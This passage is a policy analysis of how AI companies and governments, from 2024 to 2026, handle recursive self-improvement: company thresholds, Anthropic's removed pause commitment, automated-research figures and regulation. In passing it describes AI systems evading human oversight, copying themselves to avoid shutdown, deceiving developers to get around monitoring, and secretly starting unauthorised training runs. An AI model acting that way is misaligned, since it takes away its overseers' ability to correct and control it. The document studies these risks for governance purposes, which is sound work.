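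Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the pace is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

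The July revision clarified that the second test compares progress with earlier years, not with what people could now achieve without AI. If a shortage of chips limited people alone to a 3-fold gain in a year, and AI raised this to 9-fold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, because a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains. But progress would be no faster than in the earlier good years, so the second test would not be met. Anthropic argues that in this situation the trend might continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect an intelligence explosion, as Anthropic says it is. However, AI could be doing most of the research at a company that is still below the speed threshold, although the first test might detect this.

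Anthropic used to have a second, lower threshold, which it created in March 2025 by splitting its original AI research threshold in two. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher would reach it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

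Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the tests could no longer show whether it was below the threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. METR did not think this was enough to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic's current policy has no entry-level threshold, so a model that was close to the old threshold may be far from the new one. Anthropic made this change openly, in a policy with a public changelog, and concedes that it might be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds. But a threshold is supposed to bind a company when its models get close, and Anthropic removed this one at about that point.

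### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months in which developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

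OpenAI's speed test is far more demanding than Anthropic's. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, five years' progress in one year would bring a gain of about 59,000-fold. The test would also provide a late warning. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at the critical speed. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built roughly three more generations before the test was met. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and intends the superhuman scientist as the early one.

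The definition of the early indicator is therefore important, but it's vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI is already superhuman at some narrow research tasks, and argues that OpenAI should specify how a superhuman research scientist would differ from current AI.

As written, OpenAI's requirements are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI generally requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. If a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a red line, but OpenAI would set the standard for those safeguards itself and hasn't yet done so.

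OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to confirm that the risks had changed before making such an adjustment, and to announce it publicly. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets new legal requirements, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

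### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had one level for a model that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and a higher level for a model that could automate the whole process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The company thought such automation might lead to "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities", the same pattern as in Yudkowsky's toy calculation.

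The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific about speed and no longer gives the example of a threefold increase. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. This level is easier to reach than Anthropic's first test in that it concerns a single team rather than the whole research staff, but it is stricter about cost, since Anthropic allows the models to cost up to five times as much as people.

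The acceleration level gives a late warning, since a model reaches it only after it has sped up research. The latest version, from April 2026, partly addresses this with "tracked capability levels", which Google DeepMind (2025) added in certain domains to help it spot risks sooner. The company also combined its sections on machine-learning research and misalignment, which seems sensible because a model that is good at AI research is more dangerous if it also hides what it is doing.

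Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it makes a model with a critical capability generally available. Since September 2025 it has also applied this approach to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research, which matters more for self-improvement than any rule about release. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds the new section on governance thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement.

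### Who approves, and what

All three companies require some kind of human approval, but of something different from what the Beijing signatories had in mind.

| | What triggers the rule? | What needs approval? | From whom? | May the company proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing clause | Any copying or self-improvement by an AI system | The copying or improvement itself | A human, unspecified | Only with human approval and assistance |
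| Anthropic | AI could replace its research staff, or progress doubles | A report on the risks | Chief executive and a responsible officer; sometimes the board and a trust | Yes, with promises to delay in two situations |
| OpenAI | AI as a research assistant (High) or full automation (Critical) | Safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Yes at High; at Critical, only after specifying adequate safeguards |
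| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up research, or automates a team's work | A safety case | A corporate governance body | Yes, once the body approves |

Anthropic's procedure is the most detailed. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and any development plans that depend on it. They must also see colleagues' criticisms of the draft. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

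This helps make approval meaningful, because the approvers have a written argument and many people could notice if it was poor. But it isn't approval of each successor, let alone of each change. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model could be working on its successor in the meantime.

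Outside reviewers must examine the report if a model has reached the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They can criticise the company in public but, unlike the independent experts in the Venice proposal, they can't stop it.

None of the three companies requires human assistance. Anthropic's first test is met when its models no longer need any help from researchers. The company would respond with better security, more monitoring and more thorough testing, but it does not promise to keep people involved in the work. A fully automated training cycle could therefore comply with Anthropic's policy and still violate the Beijing clause.

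### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was closer to a prohibition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

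Anthropic removed this unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to acting alone on the industry recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

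Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a model that has reached the threshold, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that the risks were contained, or until it lost its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has good safety measures, Anthropic would wait until its own were at least as good.

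This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case and may well be the most likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations but does not promise one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, replies that the policy had always allowed for revisions and had specifically mentioned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair point about the text, but it doesn't do much to answer the complaint, because people most need such commitments when competition is intense, which is when the company could withdraw them.

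Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses and the others set the pace, "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it thought this situation was likely, so the promise was never tested.

### The June 2026 essay

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which contains a lot of evidence about how far the company had automated its own work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain.

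These numbers don't mean that Anthropic had reached its threshold. One person's output can increase fourfold while overall progress falls well short of doubling, partly because experiments still need chips and someone has to decide which ones are worth running.

One experiment in the essay shows that people may have little left to do. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and how to score it, but the agents designed every experiment. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

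Under the Beijing clause, choosing the problem and the scoring might count as assistance, but only barely. Anthropic's code review raises a similar question. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it becomes part of the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. This is useful, since people had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. If Claude also wrote the code, the reviewer may share its blind spots.

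In the essay, Anthropic also called for the option of a slowdown. Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) presented this as a call for a global pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* more accurately described it as a request that AI companies prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Calls for Coordinated Industry Pause on Frontier AI Development* (2026) summarises what a pause would require. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Otherwise, as heise online's *Skynet scenario* explains, less cautious developers could use the pause to catch up.

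The conditions are reasonable, but no one could meet them in June 2026 because the means of checking didn't exist. In practice, Anthropic was proposing to continue while people worked on the tools needed for a pause. A month earlier, Clark had estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On that forecast, about two and a half years remained to agree on a way to verify a pause.

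The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a simpler test of Anthropic's sincerity (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company with the best model should agree not to use it for research on more advanced AI, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard thought the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This isn't quite right, because the second-best company could use the model to overtake the first, and a third could then overtake the second. Howard also opposes slowing down and would rather make self-improvement available to everyone. But he did identify a step Anthropic could have taken without waiting for an international agreement, which was to limit how it used its own best model.

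### What Anthropic told investors

In August 2026 Anthropic published another Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the decision to raise the report's risk level was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The report covers Model 2, an apparently internal system that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged.

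Anthropic's filing for its share offering became public in late October, and *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) links to an amended version from 2 November. According to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), Anthropic held that its current models had not crossed the threshold for recursive self-improvement but that future ones might soon.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, was the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company claimed it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

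Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a document like this, so the warnings about the threshold and about losing to rivals may both sound more definite than they are. Even so, the company told shareholders that its success depended on automating AI research, which its safety policy treats as one of the most dangerous things AI could do.

Ownership also affects who can block a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are just as risky, its policy requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the board. This is the strongest internal check on a company in a race. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and doubts that it functions as a safety body at all.

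### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI made self-improvement an explicit goal. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company announced that it had achieved its aim of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Two months later, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI published figures on its progress. It estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

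Because the success rate is only 46%, people still have to check the results and redo about half of the work. For now, then, OpenAI's practice probably satisfies even the "assistance" part of the Beijing clause. But the rate doubled in seven months, and the goal for 2028 is to do without that help.

The goal, for which OpenAI has published a date, also looks a lot like the Critical level in the company's framework. An automated researcher need not be superhuman and might not make progress five times as fast, but if it were superhuman or that fast, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, for which it has not published a date.

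OpenAI also has few outsiders to check whether a model has reached its self-improvement threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report without an external evaluator. The company had brought in two organisations to test for biological risks and three for cyberattacks, among them the American and British governments' AI institutes. The paper recommends that independent bodies decide when a model has reached a threshold, because OpenAI has a large commercial interest in the answer.

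### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft drafted a *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing its task. The code requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

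Frameworks like OpenAI's restrict what the company does once a model has a dangerous ability, while Microsoft's code restricts how the model behaves, whatever its abilities. If the code worked, it would prevent something like the Fudan scenario in which a system copied itself to avoid a shutdown. It would do less to stop a company from telling its models to build their successors, because a model that followed those instructions would be respecting human control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

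### The charge of inconsistency

Critics accuse the companies of pursuing what their own staff warned about in "Pacing the Frontier". The November open letter made much the same charge against Anthropic.

There is little dispute about the facts behind the charge, since they come from the companies themselves. Anthropic replies that stopping alone would only give the lead to less careful developers, and that it is better to stay at the front, publish its findings and push for rules that apply to everyone. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

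This reply is stronger when the competition is close. If rivals are a few months behind, a pause by one company would delay self-improving AI by a few months at most. But every leading developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and each one that does so strengthens the argument for the others.

The reply may justify continuing to automate research while competitors do, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had no outside evaluator for self-improvement when it had several for other risks, or why Anthropic removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Both companies could have done better on these points without slowing down. Anthropic's plan to let evaluators work inside the company is an improvement, and OpenAI could do the same without giving up its lead.

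## How governments responded, 2024 to 2026

No government appears to have banned recursive self-improvement or made it conditional on human approval, as the scientists in Beijing proposed in March 2024. The EU comes closest, because developers who follow its code of practice have to assess whether their models can copy themselves, improve themselves or automate AI research, but they don't need a regulator's permission to continue. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief reportedly asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement. The leaders who issued joint statements that autumn asked for testing and oversight instead.

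### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

Governments took up self-replication in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it on 22 May 2024, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with a list of ministers that includes the United States but not China, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

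The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that the ministers were concerned a model might "evade human oversight", and listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as one way it could do so. "Adaptation" might include some self-improvement, but it poorly describes a model training a stronger successor, which the Beijing clause covers explicitly.

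The ministers promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government said it was the first time countries had agreed to do this. A threshold for self-replication could have turned the Beijing red line into something a regulator could test. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain didn't sign its closing statement.

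### The EU's code of practice

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including that they might make copies of themselves or train other models. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, two days after the Beijing meeting ended, but negotiators had settled the text before the meeting, so the recital can't have been a response to the Beijing statement.

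The practical requirements are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The abilities they must consider include self-replication, self-improvement and automating AI research and development. The Beijing red line sets a limit on much the same acts, while the code requires developers to investigate them.

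Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. In one respect this is stricter than the Beijing clause, which doesn't require an improvement to be safe. But the developer sets the level of acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets it.

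The AI Office can demand information and, since August 2026, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore punish a poor assessment, which nobody can do under the Beijing statement. It doesn't approve each model beforehand.

Signing the code is voluntary, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on loss of control, and Meta refused to sign.

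The EU AI Act's treatment of internal models is a weakness. Its duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the EU market. Under recital 97, a company's own model can fall outside them if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if the use doesn't affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model used to train next year's product is essential to that product. The company could reply that only the finished product reaches anyone outside. If companies keep their best research systems for internal use, whether the Act covers those systems may depend on which argument prevails.

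The EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse in unrelated matters. None of the bans concerns self-improvement.

### State laws and a federal bill in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 addresses self-improvement indirectly. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user. A company has to consider self-improvement only if it thinks self-improvement could lead to such an incident, and a company that expects progress to stay gradual might conclude that it couldn't.

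The law is stronger than the EU's on internal use. A large developer's published framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. That may be too slow for automated research. A company moving at the speed OpenAI's framework treats as critical could build about three generations of models between summaries.

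Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This might well cover an agent that secretly started an unauthorised training run, but it wouldn't cover one that openly trained a successor as instructed, however capable the successor was. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

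New York's legislature came closer to naming self-improvement. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 required developers to describe how they would test whether someone could use a model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. That reasonably describes one step in a self-improvement loop. It also prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law but required companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

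In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is more like an approval rule. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes a system's capacity to modify or enhance itself in ways that could get around human control. But the bill defines deployment as giving outsiders access, so a developer could still use an unreleased model to train its successor.

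| | How does it cover self-improvement or copying? | Duty to assess? | Duty to report? | Government approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Names self-replication, self-improvement and automated AI research | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, through evasion of control and risks from internal use | Yes | Yes, including summaries on internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Names the use of a model to create another | Yes | Yes, for safety incidents | No |
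| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Names self-modification in its definition of superintelligence | Yes, through a federal programme | Yes | Compulsory testing before deployment |

If a company let its agents run a whole training cycle after one person clicked "approve", the Beijing clause would probably forbid it because no human would be assisting. Under the EU code, the company would need to have assessed the risk and found it acceptable, if the Act covered the model. In California, it would need to follow its own published framework and include any assessment in its next summary. Neither the EU code nor California's rules would require the company to wait for an official's decision.

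### China

China's official documents mentioned self-replication early. In September 2024, a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and doesn't bind companies. It describes the danger as a future one, although the Fudan group reported its first self-replication experiments three months after the first version appeared.

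The clearest warning about self-improvement came from Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the 24 members of the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, he warned that AI in charge of its own training might escape human control, and argued that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. He added that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI found the speech notable because Zheng had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI.

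The speech shows that an expert the Politburo trusted took recursive self-improvement seriously. He may not have told the Politburo this, since he gave the speech three months after the briefing, and only one of his slides was about safety and governance.

The organisers of the same conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Concordia AI's summary of the plan's safety provisions includes risk assessments, emergency responses, shared testing platforms and a global system for exchanging information about threats, but no limit on self-improvement. The plan could still help enforce limits, because countries that accept each other's tests could agree more easily that a system had exceeded one. However, it came out in the conference's name rather than the central government's, and nobody has publicly named the bodies that would implement it.

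At the conference, five more Chinese companies joined the 17 that had already signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, and the signatories added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields". They didn't define these risks, so it's unclear whether they include self-improvement.

A year later, Xi Jinping spoke at the conference in person for the first time and referred to AI's "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of such risks from AI specifically. He had raised the subject at a Politburo study session in January, but while discussing future technologies in general.

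Arcesati doubts that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean by control. Chinese policy has long required AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control broadly, including the preservation of people's judgement and power. But Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", and Arcesati thinks "inherent" might refer to flaws in the models themselves.

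Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a modest shift. Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu suggests this is because Chinese models have nearly caught up with the best, which makes the dangers less remote and gives Beijing a reason to appeal to foreign audiences worried about them. She leaves open whether action will follow, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects stricter testing before release, because Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response mechanisms.

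A rule on self-improvement could fit any of these interpretations, but Xi didn't propose one. His support for open-source AI would make such a rule harder to enforce, because once a company has released a model's weights, the Chinese government can't require approval for what people abroad do with them.

### The UN human rights chief

In June 2026 the UN's new scientific panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether people misused it or it acted by itself (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' fear that AI might threaten humanity's existence. He asked for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety (Euronews, 2026) and called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

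A week later, Türk sent an open letter to countries and AI developers. According to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he urged countries to press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until researchers find out how to make it safe. If so, he was the most senior international official known to have asked for a limit on this process.

Brakel is the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a limit, and the wording is his paraphrase. In the UN News report on the letter, carried by Global Issues as *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), Türk asks the countries that host AI companies to make them report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to require companies to check their effects on human rights. Neither that report nor AFP's, carried by The New Indian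 Express as *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), mentions self-improvement. Both reports are short, so Brakel may still be right, but the omission suggests that journalists didn't consider the request the most important part of the letter.

As Brakel describes it, the request combines parts of the earlier clauses. Like the Superintelligence Statement, it would last until the science improved, and like the Rome Declaration, it concerns what companies do. It is milder than either because "limit" allows some self-improvement and "press" allows persuasion rather than law. A High Commissioner can't impose rules on anyone, so a request was probably the most he could do.

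Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on companies to pace AI development so that safeguards could keep up. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Türk welcomed the proposal but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and argued that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept. This is the main difference between his position and that of the companies' own employees, who in July had asked the US government only to support work on pacing tools.

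### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. It had signatories from 20 countries at the launch, 22 leaders in all, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day the signatories were 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

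In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they don't mention self-improvement or copying. They want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

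Testing before deployment would do little about a model that improves itself inside a company. In their third request, which is more relevant, the leaders ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The ability to automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for one of these thresholds.

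The leaders are asking for a meeting, however, not a halt, so a company could continue while the governments arranged it. During an intelligence explosion, even a delay of a few weeks might matter. Still, a standing duty to meet would improve on the situation in 2026, when governments can learn from a company's own report that it has reached a threshold but have no agreed next step.

Brakel called the appeal an excellent first step but wanted more, including investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. He also warned governments not to protect the companies from lawsuits in return for their cooperation.

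### The Paris Call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the next attempt on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first signatories. All these countries except France had joined the September appeal, but the other 15 of its original 20 countries were missing. Unlike in September, companies signed alongside governments. The ten companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Yoshua Bengio signed for LawZero, the research organisation he founded.

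The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It would cover dangers from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They would publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format. They also promised to ensure compliance "across the model lifecycle" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

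The last phrase is useful for regulating self-improvement because a model's life cycle begins long before its release, so a national standard on automated research could apply while a company was still using a model internally. But the promise has effect only where an authority has written such a standard, and the signatories didn't commit to writing one.

The signatories also promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The Rome Declaration similarly says that someone must be able to halt a self-improving system, but the laureates made this a condition for starting the process. The Paris Call requires outside testing only "where appropriate", and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that the agreement was too weak.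 The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The criticism is fair if the aim was to set a red line. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed a text that accepts oversight by national authorities, which is more than they had promised in Seoul, where each company chose its own thresholds.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, as The Star reported at the launch in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Governments will almost certainly miss this deadline. Stanciuc noted in early September that no such agreement existed with four months left, and neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call contains a list of prohibited behaviour. By early December less than a month remained, and countries that have not settled on a list are very unlikely to negotiate one and agree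 how to enforce it in that time.

Officials have announced plans that extend well past the campaign's deadline. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. If countries took the full year, the framework would arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

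It might not contain red lines either. In a speech the United Nations published earlier, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. A baseline is a minimum standard a system must meet, so it could ban unapproved self-improvement, but it could just as easily require testing for it.

### Why governments have not adopted a prohibition

Few officials have proposed prohibiting self-improvement, so governments have rarely had to explain why they don't prohibit it. The reasons they give are mostly objections to strict AI rules in general.

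The American government's main reasons are economic competition and national independence. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In a Security Council debate that September, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control. An international red line enforced by an inspectorate is close to what he rejected.

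Britain put forward a different idea in the same debate. Its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, expected "super-powerful AI" to flood people's lives and politics, and saw "resilience" as the only way forward, according to the United Nations. Resilience, or preparing to withstand a danger, makes sense for cyberattacks, which are bound to happen, but is less convincing for recursive self-improvement, which a small number of companies would have to start deliberately.

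California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a more technical reason in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom objected that it applied only to the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a good point about self-improvement, which doesn't always need an expensive training run, but it supports a rule based on what systems can do rather than no rule at all.

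Other governments cited uncertainty and the benefits of AI. The ministers in Seoul wanted more evidence about highly autonomous systems, and the signatories in Paris wanted to protect people without discouraging research and the spread of AI. China's premier, Li Qiang, also called for a balance between development and safety in 2025, but insisted that people should always control AI. Uncertainty was a better reason in 2024 than it is now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Türk rejected the argument about innovation, arguing that nobody should have to give up their human rights for progress.

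Competition is the hardest of these reasons to answer. If one country restricted self-improvement on its own, another might take the lead, as Anthropic says of a company that pauses alone. But for governments this is a reason to seek an agreement, because they can make treaties and don't face the antitrust problems that companies do. Türk asked China and the United States in particular to align their rules so that competition between them wouldn't become a "race to the bottom". The two governments were starting a bilateral dialogue on AI in 2026, and Lu thought safety might be one of the few subjects on which their interests overlapped.
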